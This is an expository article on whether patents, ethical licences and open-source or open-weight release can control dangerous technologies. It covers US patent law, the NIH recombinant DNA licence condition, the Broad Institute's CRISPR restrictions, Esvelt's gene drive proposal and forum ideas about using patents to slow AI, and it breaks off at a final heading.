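# Patents and open source as ways to control dangerous technologies

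## What patents and open source each allow and forbid

A patent is a government grant that lets its holder forbid others to make, use or sell an invention in one territory, usually for 20 years from filing. In return, the holder must publish how the invention works. Open source is a way of releasing a work, most often software, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. Lawmakers created patents and programmers created open-source licences mainly to encourage new work, but both also help determine who may use a technique and who can learn it. People who worry about proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to more people, firms or states, have therefore looked to each as a means of control.

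### The life of a patent

To get a patent, an inventor files an application with a patent office. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) requires that the invention work, be new and not be an obvious change to something older, and that the application clearly describe how to make and use it. Nobody can patent a law of nature, a physical phenomenon or an abstract idea. The application's claims are numbered sentences that define what the inventor wants to control. A competitor who reaches the same result by a method outside the claims, called a design-around, owes the patent holder nothing.

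Inventors get exclusive rights to an invention in exchange for disclosing how to make it, which lawyers call the patent bargain. In *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the drug company Amgen because it had claimed a whole class of antibodies, potentially millions more than it had taught skilled people to make. The same rule applies to anyone who tries to control a broad family of dangerous inventions with one patent, so the more they claim, the more they have to publish about how to make those inventions.

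The USPTO publishes most applications 18 months or more after filing, often before an examiner has reached a decision. An applicant who is then refused has disclosed the invention to the public without getting a patent. However, applicants who promise not to file abroad can keep a US application unpublished until grant, and the government can block publication with a secrecy order if it sees a threat to national security.

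Examiners compare the claims with what people already knew, then grant or deny the patent. An applicant who is denied can appeal to a board. After the grant, the holder has to pay fees to keep the patent in force. *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020) lists the US fees for a large company at the time as $1,600 after three and a half years, $3,600 after seven and a half and $7,400 after eleven and a half. If the holder stops paying, or when the term runs out, anyone may use the invention unless another patent covers it.

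The patent office does not enforce patents. To stop an infringer, the owner has to discover the infringement, sue in federal court and show that the product or process falls within the patent's claims. The accused party can deny that, and can also argue that the office should never have granted the patent. Courts presume that a US patent is valid, but they do strike some down.

### Injunction or money

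A patent owner who wins an infringement suit may receive damages, an injunction (a court order to stop) or both. For ordinary businesses the difference is often only financial, but an owner who wants to keep a technology out of use generally needs an injunction, because an infringer who only has to pay damages can keep using it.

US courts once granted injunctions to winning patent owners almost as a matter of course. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange* (2006). MercExchange held a patent on a method of running an online market and had tried to license it to eBay. The Court held that a patent owner, like any other plaintiff, must show four things:

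- that it has suffered an irreparable injury;
- that money cannot adequately compensate for the injury;
- that the balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an order;
- that an injunction would not harm the public interest.

The justices also rejected the opposite rule, under which an owner who only licenses a patent and sells no product could never get an injunction. Justice Kennedy, however, warned in a concurring opinion that firms that rely on licensing fees (critics call them patent trolls) could use the threat of an injunction to extract exorbitant payments.

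Twenty years later, courts still refuse injunctions under this test. In *Collision Communications, Inc. v. Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd* (2026), a jury had found that Samsung wilfully infringed four patents and had awarded about $445 million. Collision, which sells no competing product, asked for an injunction on one of the four. The judge observed that money has become the usual remedy, but accepted that an owner who makes nothing can suffer irreparable harm and that Collision had. The judge still refused the injunction because Collision had not shown that the balance of hardships favoured it or that the public interest would not suffer, according to the patent-law blog Comparative Patent Remedies (2026). Collision has since appealed, according to Law360's *Federal Circuit Told Injunction Against Samsung Is Warranted*.

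The Office of Senator Coons (2025) has promoted a one-sentence bill that would restore a presumption in favour of injunctions, which an infringer could rebut by showing harm to the public. Europe is already friendlier to patent owners. The Unified Patent Court, which opened in June 2023 and hears cases for a group of EU states, grants injunctions almost automatically, according to the abstract of a paper by Stefania Fusco and Valerio Sterzi in Comparative Patent Remedies' *Fusco and Sterzi on Patent Injunctions in Europe* (2026). They report that nearly half of the plaintiffs there are American. An owner who would rather stop a product than be paid for it would do better in that court than in Texas.

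### What a patent holder cannot do

According to USPTO guidance, a patent lets its holder stop others from using an invention but doesn't give the holder a right to use it. The holder's own use depends on other people's patents and on the rest of the law. Suppose firm A patents an enzyme that cuts DNA, and firm B later patents a more accurate version. Neither firm can make the improved version without the other's permission. Similarly, a patent on a poison doesn't exempt anyone from the laws on poisons. Refusing a patent therefore doesn't ban an invention, and anyone may use it unless another law forbids it.

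A patent also applies only where it was granted. A US patent covers the United States and its territories. It lets the holder block imports, but it does not restrict what a laboratory does in another country. An inventor who wants protection elsewhere must apply country by country or through a regional body such as the European Patent Office. Treaties make this easier. One international application can begin the process in more than 150 countries, and an inventor who files at home has 12 months to file abroad and keep the original filing date. Each office still makes its own decision, and there is no worldwide patent. The published text can be read anywhere, and in a country where the inventor never obtained a patent, a reader may lawfully follow the instructions.

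Governments can override a patent even in the holder's own country. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, *Patent and copyright cases*, a patent owner whose invention the US government uses without a licence may sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation" but has no other remedy. The same applies when a contractor uses the invention for the government with its authorisation or consent. An inventor who objects to a weapon can therefore seek compensation but cannot halt production. Where public money paid for the research, the government may owe nothing, since under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 the funding agency keeps a free and irrevocable licence to inventions that universities and small firms make with its grants. Some other countries go further and issue compulsory licences, which allow private parties to use a patent against the owner's wishes if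 they meet certain conditions.

### Research on patented inventions

Scientists in the United States mostly may not experiment freely with patented technology, though many people assume they may. The leading case is *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), decided by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that handles US patent cases. John Madey, a physicist, personally owned two patents on equipment for free-electron lasers and brought his laboratory from Stanford to Duke in 1989. Duke removed him as the laboratory's director in 1997. He resigned the next year and sued after the university kept using some of the equipment.

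The trial court sided with Duke, reasoning that the law exempts experiments by a non-profit university. The Federal Circuit reversed that ruling and sent the case back, holding that the exemption covers only acts done "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". University research does not qualify even when nobody expects to sell anything, because teaching students, raising the institution's standing and attracting grants are a university's business. Cai, in a commentary also titled *Madey v. Duke University*, concluded that the court had practically eliminated the defence for academic research. Congress has kept a separate, limited exemption for work towards drug approval.

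Germany and Britain exempt more research from patent infringement than the United States does. Their statutes permit experiments on a patented invention itself, for instance to learn whether and how it works, though using a patented tool to study something else generally still needs a licence. The narrower American exemption lets a patent holder stop a laboratory's risky experiments, but also lets the holder stop scientists who want to measure the risk or build a defence against it.

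### One AI model, several rights

Besides patents, copyright and trade-secret law can also protect a technology. Copyright protects the expression in an original work and arises as soon as the author writes it, without an application. Amanda Brock, who heads the open-source organisation OpenUK, explained in Heavybit's *Emerging Legal Challenges for Open Source in the Age of AI* that nobody may copy the exact text of copyrighted code, but anyone may take the idea and build it again, whereas a patent covers the idea however a programmer writes it. The idea must be a concrete invention, because abstract ideas can't be patented. Trade-secret law protects valuable information for as long as its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It doesn't require publication, but it doesn't protect against a competitor who works out the secret independently.

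Meta released the language model Llama 2 in 2023. It could seek a patent on a new training method if it claimed a specific technical process, though Calvin and Leung note that the Supreme Court's 2014 *Alice* decision made broad software patents harder to obtain and enforce. Meta could instead have kept the method secret, but it described much of the training in a paper, and whatever the paper disclosed was no longer secret. Publishing also limited Meta's patent options, because an inventor who publishes has one year to file in the United States and can no longer get a patent in most other countries.

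Copyright covers the code that Meta's engineers wrote, and a patent might cover what the code does. The weights are harder to classify. They are the numbers that training produces, 70 billion in the largest Llama 2 model, and they hold what the model has learned. Copyright in them is doubtful because an automatic procedure sets their values and American copyright requires a human author. Trade-secret law protects weights well while a company keeps them on its own servers. Once the company publishes them, it has to rely on the terms users accept when they download the files and on any patent that covers running such a model.

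Other people own the copyright in much of the text in the training *data* of a model like Llama 2. A developer can still treat its selection and mixture of that text as a trade secret, and Meta did not list its sources for Llama 2.

AI companies use all of these rights at once. Calvin and Leung found that large developers were patenting aggressively while giving away much of their software. They attributed this to defensive patenting, in which a company collects patents so that it can sue back if a rival sues. In 2013, Suzanne Michel, a Google patent lawyer, compared the arrangement to mutually assured destruction. Defensive patents restrain very little as long as no company sues.

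### Open source and its conditions

The author of open-source code keeps the copyright and uses it to give everyone permission in advance, on stated terms. Since 1998 the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation, has maintained the Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria that most of the software world accepts as the test of whether a licence is open source. Users must be able to get the source code, change it and pass it on, changed or unchanged, without paying a royalty. The licence must not discriminate against any person or group.

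The ban on discrimination against fields of endeavour is the criterion that matters most for dangerous technology. A licence may not forbid the use of a program in any field, such as business or genetic research, to take the definition's own examples. A licence that allowed every use except the design of biological weapons would therefore not qualify, even if few people objected to the exception. Developers do publish AI models under licences with such exceptions, but those licences are not open source by this definition. Release is also hard to undo. When European lawmakers suggested that developers might put code on trial and later withdraw it, Brock told Heavybit that nobody can take open source back once it is out.

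Licences that meet the definition differ in what they require. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, require little beyond keeping the author's notice. Copyleft licences require reciprocity. Under the GNU General Public License, the best known of them, anyone who distributes a changed version must offer its source code under the same licence. A company or government that changes a copyleft program and runs it privately does not have this duty, although the stricter Affero licence extends it to anyone who offers the changed program to users over a network. Copyleft keeps later versions open to inspection but does not limit what people do with them.

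A company that releases code under a copyright licence alone could still sue the people who run it for infringing its patents. The Apache 2.0 licence, from 2004, prevents most such suits. Under it, everyone who contributes code grants every user a free, worldwide and normally irrevocable licence to those of the contributor's patents that the contribution necessarily infringes. A user who sues, claiming that the software infringes a patent, loses the patent licences that came with it. A patent owner who has not contributed to the project can still sue. Facebook once tried a much broader penalty with React, its popular toolkit for building web pages, under which users would have lost their licences if they ever brought a patent suit against Facebook. Calvin and Leung recount that developers protested and the company dropped the plan.

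A developer who releases software under the Apache patent grant can no longer use their own patents to stop anyone from using that software.

### Open weights

Programmers need the source code of ordinary software to understand and change it. An AI model has no single equivalent. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and retrain it for new tasks. The weights alone do not reveal the training data or the full training procedure, and the licence may include restrictions that an open-source licence cannot. Meta's terms for Llama 2 prohibited a list of harmful uses and required the largest technology companies to request separate permission. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model under the permissive MIT licence in 2025 but did not release the training data. Neither model meets the Open Source Initiative's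 2024 definition of open-source AI, which requires the weights, the code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, argue that an AI system need not be entirely "open" or entirely "closed". They divide a system into seven components, including computing power, data, source code, weights and the instructions that steer a deployed model, each of which a developer can open to a different degree. They criticize American policy documents for treating "open source" and "open weight" as the same thing. Which components a developer opens matters for safety, because publishing the weights gives other people the capability itself, while publishing the data or the test records mostly helps outsiders check the developer's work.

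### Patents and openness as safeguards

Patent holders and governments can use patent law to limit a dangerous technology in several ways. A holder can grant ethical licences, which forbid harmful uses or require safety measures, and can sue users who breach those terms for infringement. A holder can also keep a blocking patent, licensing nobody and asking the courts to stop anyone who uses the invention. A government can own the patents and choose the users itself. It can also refuse to grant patents, as the United States does for inventions useful only in atomic weapons, which removes the commercial reward without forbidding the work. Or it can impose secrecy, giving up the publication that inventors normally provide in exchange for a patent.

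Defenders of open source think this puts too much trust in whoever holds the right. They argue that a powerful technology is safer when many independent people can examine it, find its faults and build defences, and when no single company or state controls it. Nobel and colleagues also discuss a case that complicates this argument. Criminals built WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and convincing phishing emails, on GPT-J, an open model released under Apache 2.0. That licence permits any use, though a stricter one would hardly have deterred people already breaking the law.

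## The view that patent holders should license on safety conditions

Ethical licences attach safety conditions to the use of a patent. Supporters see them as a way to control a risky technique between its invention and the first law about it. The inventor usually understands the technique before officials do and can write limits into a contract without waiting for a vote. The patent holder can set different limits for a seed company and a drug company, and can change them as evidence comes in. American health officials considered this idea in 1976, soon after biologists had learned to move genes between unrelated species.

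### NIH and recombinant DNA

In 1973, researchers led by Stanley Cohen at Stanford University and Herbert Boyer at the University of California joined DNA from two sources in a test tube and got bacteria to copy the result. The technique, called recombinant DNA, might let bacteria make insulin and other drugs cheaply, but biologists feared that someone would create a dangerous microbe and let it escape. They paused some experiments while they worked out rules. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, issued safety guidelines. Bernard Talbot of NIH later explained that these gave each type of experiment a level of "physical containment", meaning barriers such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and a level of "biological containment", meaning weakened microbes unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

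The guidelines applied only to researchers who took NIH money, so a drug company could ignore them. Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on the technique, and Stanford asked NIH how it should handle patents of this kind. NIH had some influence over licensing because its parent, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (DHEW), had helped pay for the research. Under standing agreements, the department let universities own the inventions they made with its grants, subject to conditions. It could change those conditions to make a university impose safety rules on every company that wanted a licence.

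NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977) records the review that followed. In September 1976 the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, wrote to scientists, companies and public figures and set out five options:

1. The department could discourage universities from filing patents and rely on publication to stop anyone else from claiming the inventions.
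2. It could ask universities to patent their inventions and then dedicate the patents to the public, a firmer defence against rival claims.
3. It could take ownership itself and either license the patents or dedicate them to the public.
4. It could let universities keep their patents but approve every licence, on conditions such as compliance with the guidelines.
5. It could let universities keep their patents and approve only the exclusive licences, while still setting conditions for the others.

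No respondent wanted to exclude recombinant DNA from the patent agreements or to make universities give their patents away. Some, including four members of NIH's advisory committee on recombinant DNA, wanted the department to own the patents. Many more supported using licences to extend the guidelines to industry. Companies had reservations about a compulsory rule, but most found this one acceptable. They pointed out that someone would have to adapt the guidelines to industrial work, and that only legislation or regulation could cover everybody.

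Respondents disagreed about who should monitor licensees. One told NIH that universities lacked the capacity, so the federal government would have to do it. Another thought universities should do it, because the government was not the main enforcer of other patents. Several called the whole method "awkward at best" and expected it to be temporary. Of the federal agencies NIH consulted, only the Department of Justice wanted the government to own all recombinant DNA inventions made with public money.

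NIH concluded that licence conditions were "not an adequate substitute" for legislation but were warranted in its absence. It recommended that universities keep their patent rights on the usual terms, with one amendment. A university could license a recombinant DNA invention only to a company that agreed to follow the guidelines' physical and biological containment standards in any production or use of recombinant DNA under the licence. Fredrickson sent this decision to Stanford in March 1978. Three months later, he told a Senate subcommittee that a number of respondents had considered the method a "make-shift solution" (Fredrickson 1978, *Statement on Patent Policy*).

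The government also tried using faster patent processing as an incentive. In January 1977 the Department of Commerce ordered it for inventions involving recombinant DNA. Most members of a federal committee on such research liked the order because it gave inventors without federal funding, including foreigners, a reason to follow the guidelines. However, members of Congress had already objected, and Commerce had suspended the order in March except for inventions concerning safety.

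The licence condition left two large gaps. The government kept a free licence to each invention, and its contractors could work under that licence, so a company doing recombinant DNA research for the Defense Department did not need Stanford's permission and was not bound by the condition. NIH also believed that using a patented invention for research was not infringement. If that was right, a company could run experiments, which were the subject of much of the fear, without a licence, and needed one only when it moved towards production. The *Madey* decision showed 25 years later that American law exempts far less research than NIH had thought.

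### Stanford's licences

Niels Reimers ran patent licensing at Stanford. In *Licensing Plan*, a confidential draft from May 1976, he expected licensing to have "some value" in discouraging hazardous commercial research, because a prudent company would not pay for a long research programme without being sure of the right to sell the product. But he wrote that Stanford could not "legislate morality" through a licence, stop a licensee from doing hazardous research or prevent an accident. He proposed that each company show before signing that it understood the hazards and agree to take precautions.

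The patent office granted the first Cohen-Boyer patent in December 1980, six years after the universities applied and more than four years after NIH issued its guidelines. Stanford offered non-exclusive licences, and by the time the patents expired in 1997, 468 companies had taken one and the universities had earned about $255 million. Congress never passed the bills on recombinant DNA that NIH was waiting for, so no statute reached as many companies. The Cohen-Boyer licences are the best historical evidence for ethical licensing, because one patent owner could use one standard contract to apply a safety rule across most of a new industry.

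Stanford's licensing is much weaker evidence that the rule changed what companies did. The feared accidents did not happen, and NIH had begun to relax the guidelines before Stanford issued its first licence. Companies also had their own reasons to contain their microbes, such as the risk of lawsuits or a stricter law. Probably no licensee with much to gain from breaking the clause ever tested it.

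### The Broad Institute's terms for CRISPR

CRISPR, which scientists adapted for gene editing in 2012, uses a strand of RNA to guide a cutting enzyme to a chosen place in an organism's DNA. The Broad Institute, a non-profit research centre founded by MIT and Harvard, holds some of the main patents. In September 2016 it announced a licence that let Monsanto, then the world's largest seed company, use CRISPR in crops. The Broad's chief business officer published the restrictions that it puts in its agricultural licences. Rozen, in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, listed three:

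- **Gene drives.** Licensees may not use the technology to make them.
- **Sterile seeds.** Licensees may not create plants whose seeds won't grow, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year. They may work on plants that are naturally sterile.
- **Tobacco.** Licensees may not modify tobacco, except as a model plant in research that isn't aimed at selling tobacco, or to manufacture other products in it.

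Gene drives are the most dangerous of the three. Normally, an animal with one altered copy of a gene passes it to about half its offspring, so the alteration doesn't become more common unless it helps the animal survive or breed. To build a gene drive, a scientist inserts the altered gene together with the instructions for the CRISPR cutter. When an animal inherits this package from one parent, the cutter cuts the matching place on the chromosome from the other parent. The cell then repairs the cut by copying the package into it. The animal now has two copies, so nearly all its offspring inherit one, and the process repeats in them.

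Suppose a drive works perfectly, doesn't harm its carriers and enters a population that mates at random. If a share *p* of the population's copies of the gene carry the drive in one generation, 1 − (1 − *p*)² carry it in the next. A drive that starts at 1% reaches about 2% after one generation, 15% after four and 92% after eight. Real drives work less well, and wild populations can evolve resistance. Still, a few escaped insects could in principle alter a species across a continent. Rozen acknowledged that a drive might stop mosquitoes from spreading malaria, but warned that drives could disrupt ecosystems.

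The Broad had already set conditions for medicine in 2014, when it gave Editas Medicine an exclusive licence to develop human therapies. The licence bars Editas from modifying human embryos or germ cells (eggs, sperm and the cells that produce them), where a change would pass to later generations. It also bars Editas from modifying animal cells to create organs for transplant into people.

The Broad Institute has kept these terms stable and published its reasons for them. According to its *Licensing gene editing systems*, it has granted more than 200 non-exclusive gene-editing licences since 2014 and does not license any of the technology for human germline editing. Its *Principles for disseminating scientific innovations* repeats the bans on gene drives, sterile seeds and uses that would increase tobacco consumption. The Broad has at least shown that a patent owner can refuse certain uses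 and still find many licensees.

It may have given up little by refusing, though. Rozen noted that nobody had ever sold sterile seeds commercially and that in 2000 the UN Convention on Biological Diversity had recommended a moratorium on developing them. Federal agencies already oversaw many of the issues on the list.

### The case for ethical licences

Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues (2017), in *The rise of the ethical license*, used the Monsanto deal to argue that other inventors should attach similar conditions to their licences. At the time, scientists had called for restraint in editing human embryos, but few laws applied directly to CRISPR. They saw four advantages in acting through a licence.

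A licence needs a commitment only from the patent owner, who is often also the inventor and so well placed to foresee controversial uses. Courts can enforce it, unlike most professional guidelines. It can also be narrower than a statute. The Broad's tobacco clause, for example, forbids work on a better cigarette but allows a company to grow a medicine in tobacco leaves. Guerrini and colleagues expected companies to accept terms they had negotiated more readily than rules imposed on them.

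A lawyer can draft such a limit in two ways. If the licence leaves gene drives out of the permitted uses, a company that builds one infringes the patent. If the company instead promises not to build one, building one breaches the contract. The owner can also reserve the right to cancel the licence, a serious threat to a company with products on the market. Unlike a contract alone, a patent also binds people who never signed anything. The BioBricks Foundation, which shares standard DNA parts among biologists, gave up patents and relies on a user agreement that forbids intentionally harmful or unsafe uses. That agreement does not bind someone who gets the parts without accepting it, and Sherkow (2017), in *Patent protection for CRISPR*, considered its enforceability questionable.

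Guerrini and colleagues admitted that restrictions make a licence less valuable, since companies usually expect a discount for accepting them, and that patent holders may not want to judge questions that affect whole societies. They presented restrictive licences as a complement to public regulation and asked patent holders to publish their restrictions and reasons, though not their prices.

### Esvelt's plan for gene drives

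Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who worked out the idea of a CRISPR gene drive in 2014, wanted to use patents to make other scientists disclose their work. He had filed for a patent through Harvard after doing his work mostly on paper. A few months later, a California laboratory independently had the same idea and built a drive that turned dark fruit flies yellow. Esvelt thought its safety controls were imperfect. In MIT Technology Review's *Stop "Gene Spills" Before They Happen* (2016), he described his nightmare as "a wave of yellow flies spreading across the country".

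Under Esvelt's plan, a university laboratory would need permission to build a gene drive. To get it, the scientists would have to disclose their intentions before starting any experiment and follow containment procedures that he and others had agreed on in 2015. He compared this to copyleft in software. He was also discussing with lawyers at Harvard and MIT whether those universities could use their basic CRISPR patents to impose the same conditions. He followed his own rule with a proposed drive to make wild mice resistant to Lyme disease, publishing the designs and holding meetings on two Massachusetts islands before he began laboratory work.

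The plan also addresses a common fear among biologists, who keep quiet about their projects so that a competitor won't publish first. Esvelt reported that most would accept disclosure if everyone else had to disclose too. A patent owner could in principle require this of every laboratory at once, which a single laboratory can't achieve by being open itself.

American patent owners customarily do not enforce their patents against academic researchers, but after *Madey* they can. Jacob Sherkow, a law professor and a co-author of the Guerrini article, told MIT Technology Review that the plan could work, although Esvelt might have to sue people to make them take a licence. A year later, Sherkow wrote in his own article that the legal mechanics still had gaps to close.

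The plan would be harder to carry out in Britain or Germany, where a laboratory studying how a gene drive spreads could argue that the broader research exemption covers its work. Timing is also a problem, because an owner cannot sue until the patent office grants the patent. Harvard's patent was still an application when Esvelt announced the plan, and the California laboratory had built its drive within months.

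### Accountability

One objection to this view is that patent holders are unelected. Feeney, Cockbain and Sterckx, in *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing* (2021), accepted that ethical licences are fast and flexible and draw on expert knowledge, but objected that they let a few people settle questions of wide public importance without public debate. They called the Broad's arrangement with Editas a form of "privatised morality". Patent holders could also use licence conditions to forbid harmless or valuable uses.

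Two earlier cases support them. Myriad Genetics held patents on two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2, in which certain mutations greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. It used the patents to stop competitors from offering broader and cheaper tests until the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that nobody can patent naturally occurring human genes. In the second case, the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation owned important patents on human embryonic stem cells and restricted some uses that involved non-human embryos. Sherkow recounts that it did so while Congress was threatening to limit federal funding. Many scientists thought the foundation was closing off secular research for religious reasons rather than providing an ethical safeguard.

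Supporters can reply that the realistic alternative is often no rule at all, and that owners can make their choices more accountable by explaining them. The Broad Institute consulted outside experts before setting its agricultural terms. Its policy forbids uses that would be irresponsible in light of current science and "societal consensus", which leaves its managers less room for private opinions. This reply works well for editing human embryos to start pregnancies, since Feeney and colleagues cite research that found broad international agreement against it. It is weaker for cases like stem cells, where people disagree about what is ethical and the patent owner has to choose a side.

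Shobita Parthasarathy has proposed that governments make these decisions through the patent system instead. Feeney and colleagues thought that would be more legitimate but slower. They concluded that ethical licensing is welcome when its aims are good but not sufficient by itself, and worried that it would make proper legislation seem less urgent. The history of recombinant DNA doesn't settle whether licensing has that effect. NIH adopted the licence condition explicitly as a stopgap, and no law followed, but Congress was losing interest anyway as the danger came to look smaller.

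### Motive

Stanford was concerned about controversy as well as safety. Feeney and colleagues describe the Cohen-Boyer licences as largely the product of public-service ideals, including the prevention of public harm. But one of the three objectives in Reimers's early draft was to "minimize the potential for controversy because of the biohazards issue", and a separate section covered what he called the public relations hazard. Reimers feared that if a dangerous microbe escaped, the public would blame the universities for profiting from genetic engineering, even if their licences had nothing to do with the accident. He thought licensing was unlikely to have any practical effect in stopping a scientist whose work might release such a microbe.

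A license clause binds the licensee whether the university wrote it to protect its reputation or out of conscience. The university's motive matters later, when enforcing the clause would mean losing a paying customer. Feeney and colleagues point out that American universities have become much more commercial since the Cohen-Boyer patents. They also cite research suggesting that financial rewards can weaken people's willingness to act for the public good. If so, patent owners may gradually stop including restrictions that cost them money.

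The way universities license CRISPR adds to this concern. Sherkow describes "surrogate" companies, which license a university's invention to others while developing their own products from it. The University of California used Caribou Biosciences in this way, and the Broad used Editas for human therapies. Such a company owes its duties to its shareholders. The Broad partly addressed this problem by writing the embryo ban into Editas's licence, so Editas has no right to permit what the Broad forbade. Without such a ban, a university would have to trust the company's judgement.

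### Rival owners

Patent holders can restrict only what their own patents cover, and they don't have to restrict anything. Feeney and colleagues consider this a basic weakness of any voluntary system. Sherkow counted three groups with foundational CRISPR patents by 2017. The Broad Institute had won the first round of its American dispute with the University of California, but the European and Chinese patent offices had sided with the university and its partners, so whose licensing terms applied depended partly on the country.

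The harm a permissive owner can do depends on how the patents relate to each other. If two patents cover the same use, a company needs permission from both owners, so either can stop a gene drive by refusing. If the patents cover different tools for the same job, a company can choose the tool with the more permissive owner. For example, two older gene-editing tools, zinc-finger nucleases and TALENs, are still in use, and a ban in a CRISPR licence doesn't apply to them. They are harder to use than CRISPR, so the ban may still deter people without much skill or money.

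Some of the rivals have adopted similar limits. A standard research licence from Caribou appears to prohibit human germline modification and gene drives, as well as commercial production. MilliporeSigma, a laboratory supplier with CRISPR patents, now offers joint licences with the Broad Institute that exclude clinical editing of the human germline, among other uses. Each can still license its own patents separately. The Broad also offers joint agricultural licences with the seed company Corteva. These arrangements are a better answer to the objection than any theoretical argument, though the owners have converged on a few bans that most scientists already supported.

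### Enforcement and expiry

Guerrini and colleagues consider enforcement in court a main advantage of licences. Yet neither they nor Sherkow, writing more than 35 years after NIH's decision, cites a case in which a patent owner sued a licensee for breaking a safety or ethical condition. A lack of lawsuits might mean that licensees obey, or that nobody checks, as the respondent who told NIH that universities couldn't monitor their licensees would have expected. Rozen's explanation of the Broad's terms does not mention inspections.

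Academic laboratories are largely free of the Broad Institute's conditions because universities and other non-profit institutions need no written licence from it for their research. This policy has helped CRISPR spread quickly through science. It also means that a university laboratory doesn't have to promise not to make gene drives, as a company does when it signs an agricultural licence. The laboratory that alarmed Esvelt was at a university. He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, also worked at a university, in the Chinese city of Shenzhen. As Feeney and colleagues note, it was the Chinese authorities who punished him. A patent holder could extend its conditions to academic research, as Esvelt wanted, but it would then have to police thousands of laboratories and would slow down a lot of harmless work.

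Many scientists also get CRISPR by buying a kit that comes with conditions printed in a label licence. In the United States those conditions became harder to enforce in 2017, when the Supreme Court held in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* that once a patent owner sells an item, it cannot use patent law to control what the buyer does with it. The seller can still sue a buyer for breach of contract, but only if that buyer agreed to the terms.

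A lawsuit can also come too late. If a company breaks the tobacco clause, a court can order it to stop selling the plants and little lasting harm is done, but an escaped gene drive keeps spreading whatever the court orders. The owner of a patent on such a technology has to learn about the experiment in advance, so Esvelt's demand for disclosure may protect people better than the Broad's simple prohibition.

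Every license condition also ends when the patent expires. Guerrini and colleagues consider this a merit, because a private rule cannot become permanent and legislators still have many years to act. Expiry did little harm in the case of recombinant DNA, because the danger had turned out to be small, but it would be a problem for a technique that stayed dangerous while legislators did nothing. The first CRISPR patent applications were filed in 2012, so the earliest patents will expire in the early 2030s. After that, a company will be able to use the techniques they cover to build a gene drive without permission from the Broad or its rivals, unless a later patent or a law prevents it.

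## The view that patents should be used to block a technology

A patent owner who doubts that any safety condition would be enough can refuse to license anyone. Some people who fear particular technologies have proposed doing this. They would invent the key method before anyone else, or buy the patent from whoever did, and then sue every user until the patent expired. Companies usually hold blocking patents to protect their own products, but these activists would aim to keep anyone from ever using the invention.

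American law lets a patent owner refuse to license to anyone. In 1908 the Supreme Court upheld an injunction for a company that had left its patented paper-bag machine unused. According to Bohannan and Hovenkamp's *Concerted Refusals to License Intellectual Property Rights*, a single owner's refusal to license is virtually never an antitrust violation, and an infringer cannot defend itself by calling the refusal patent misuse. Courts are much harsher when several owners agree to refuse. A group of universities that promised one another never to license gene drives would therefore run more legal risk than a charity that bought the patents and refused on its own.

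The *eBay* test for injunctions is a bigger obstacle. An activist could argue that money can't compensate an owner who wants no royalties. The judge would still have to ask whether an injunction served the public interest, and might not agree that the technology was harmful.

### Two forum posts

*Could patent trolling delay AI timelines*, a question on an internet forum, asked whether anyone had explored aggressively enforcing software patents to postpone advanced AI. The asker thought this neither sufficient nor desirable by itself, but could imagine it as one tool in a "sliding scale of deterrence options". The question also asked whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies dangers from advanced AI, could pursue such a strategy.

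The main reply came from someone who worked on AI and held a few software patents. This person wrote that a patent on one form of learning is worth little if a rival can avoid it with a small tweak. The owner also has to detect infringement, and a company can use a patented training method without telling anyone. The asker suggested patenting a visible application instead, such as a self-driving car, though it is too late to patent that particular idea. The respondent agreed that this could work for someone who could predict applications, but saw no reason why MIRI would be especially good at predicting them. The respondent added that patents mostly bring in licensing fees, and that stopping a user takes years of litigation, which would be too slow to affect the outcome if AI advanced very quickly.

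*Patent Trolling to Save the World*, on the forum LessWrong, argues for the idea more enthusiastically. The poster, who admitted to knowing next to nothing about patent law, imagined "activist patent trolls" who would develop a harmful technology first, patent it and sue to stop everyone else from using it. They would need the expertise to invent something valuable and the altruism to give up the profits. The poster argued that billions of hens would have been better off if an animal lover had patented the battery cage and denied it to farms for 20 years. The poster also suggested that someone could patent a technique that makes AI more dangerous, or a polluting process in a country that enforces patents but does not control pollution, such as India.

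The poster also proposed a nonprofit that would buy patents and sue infringers. Inventors would apply to it and try to show that their inventions were both profitable and harmful to others. The poster expected altruistic inventors to accept less than a company would pay. Another forum post, *How to Troll for Good*, proposed using patents to regulate AI developers instead of stopping them.

The poster noted that patents expire and stop at national borders, and that secretive AI laboratories could probably infringe without getting caught. Research exemptions might also protect academics, so the poster expected patents to have little effect on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules, which few companies work on. After *Madey*, research exemptions are a more serious problem for the idea in Germany or Britain than in the United States.

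Even where academics are free to continue, the poster thought, a patent could slow a field by making it less profitable. The poster gave the example of FlashAttention, a faster way to do a central calculation in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. If an activist had patented it and refused licences, transformers would have run more slowly, the industry would have earned less and fewer people would have gone into AI research. The poster noted that a court might consider FlashAttention an unpatentable abstract idea.

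One commenter compared the scheme to a suggestion by the economist Alex Tabarrok that people who want less coal burned could buy coal mines and leave them unmined. American rules on natural resources sometimes prevent this. Federal officials cancelled an oil and gas lease near Arches National Park after learning that the winning bidder was an environmentalist. The commenter was fairly sure that no such "use it or lose it" law applied to patents, which is correct for the United States but not everywhere. India, the poster's own example, lets an interested party apply for a compulsory licence three years after a patent's grant if the owner isn't working the invention there. An official might refuse to license a polluting process, but the owner could not be sure of that.

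### Objections from the commenters

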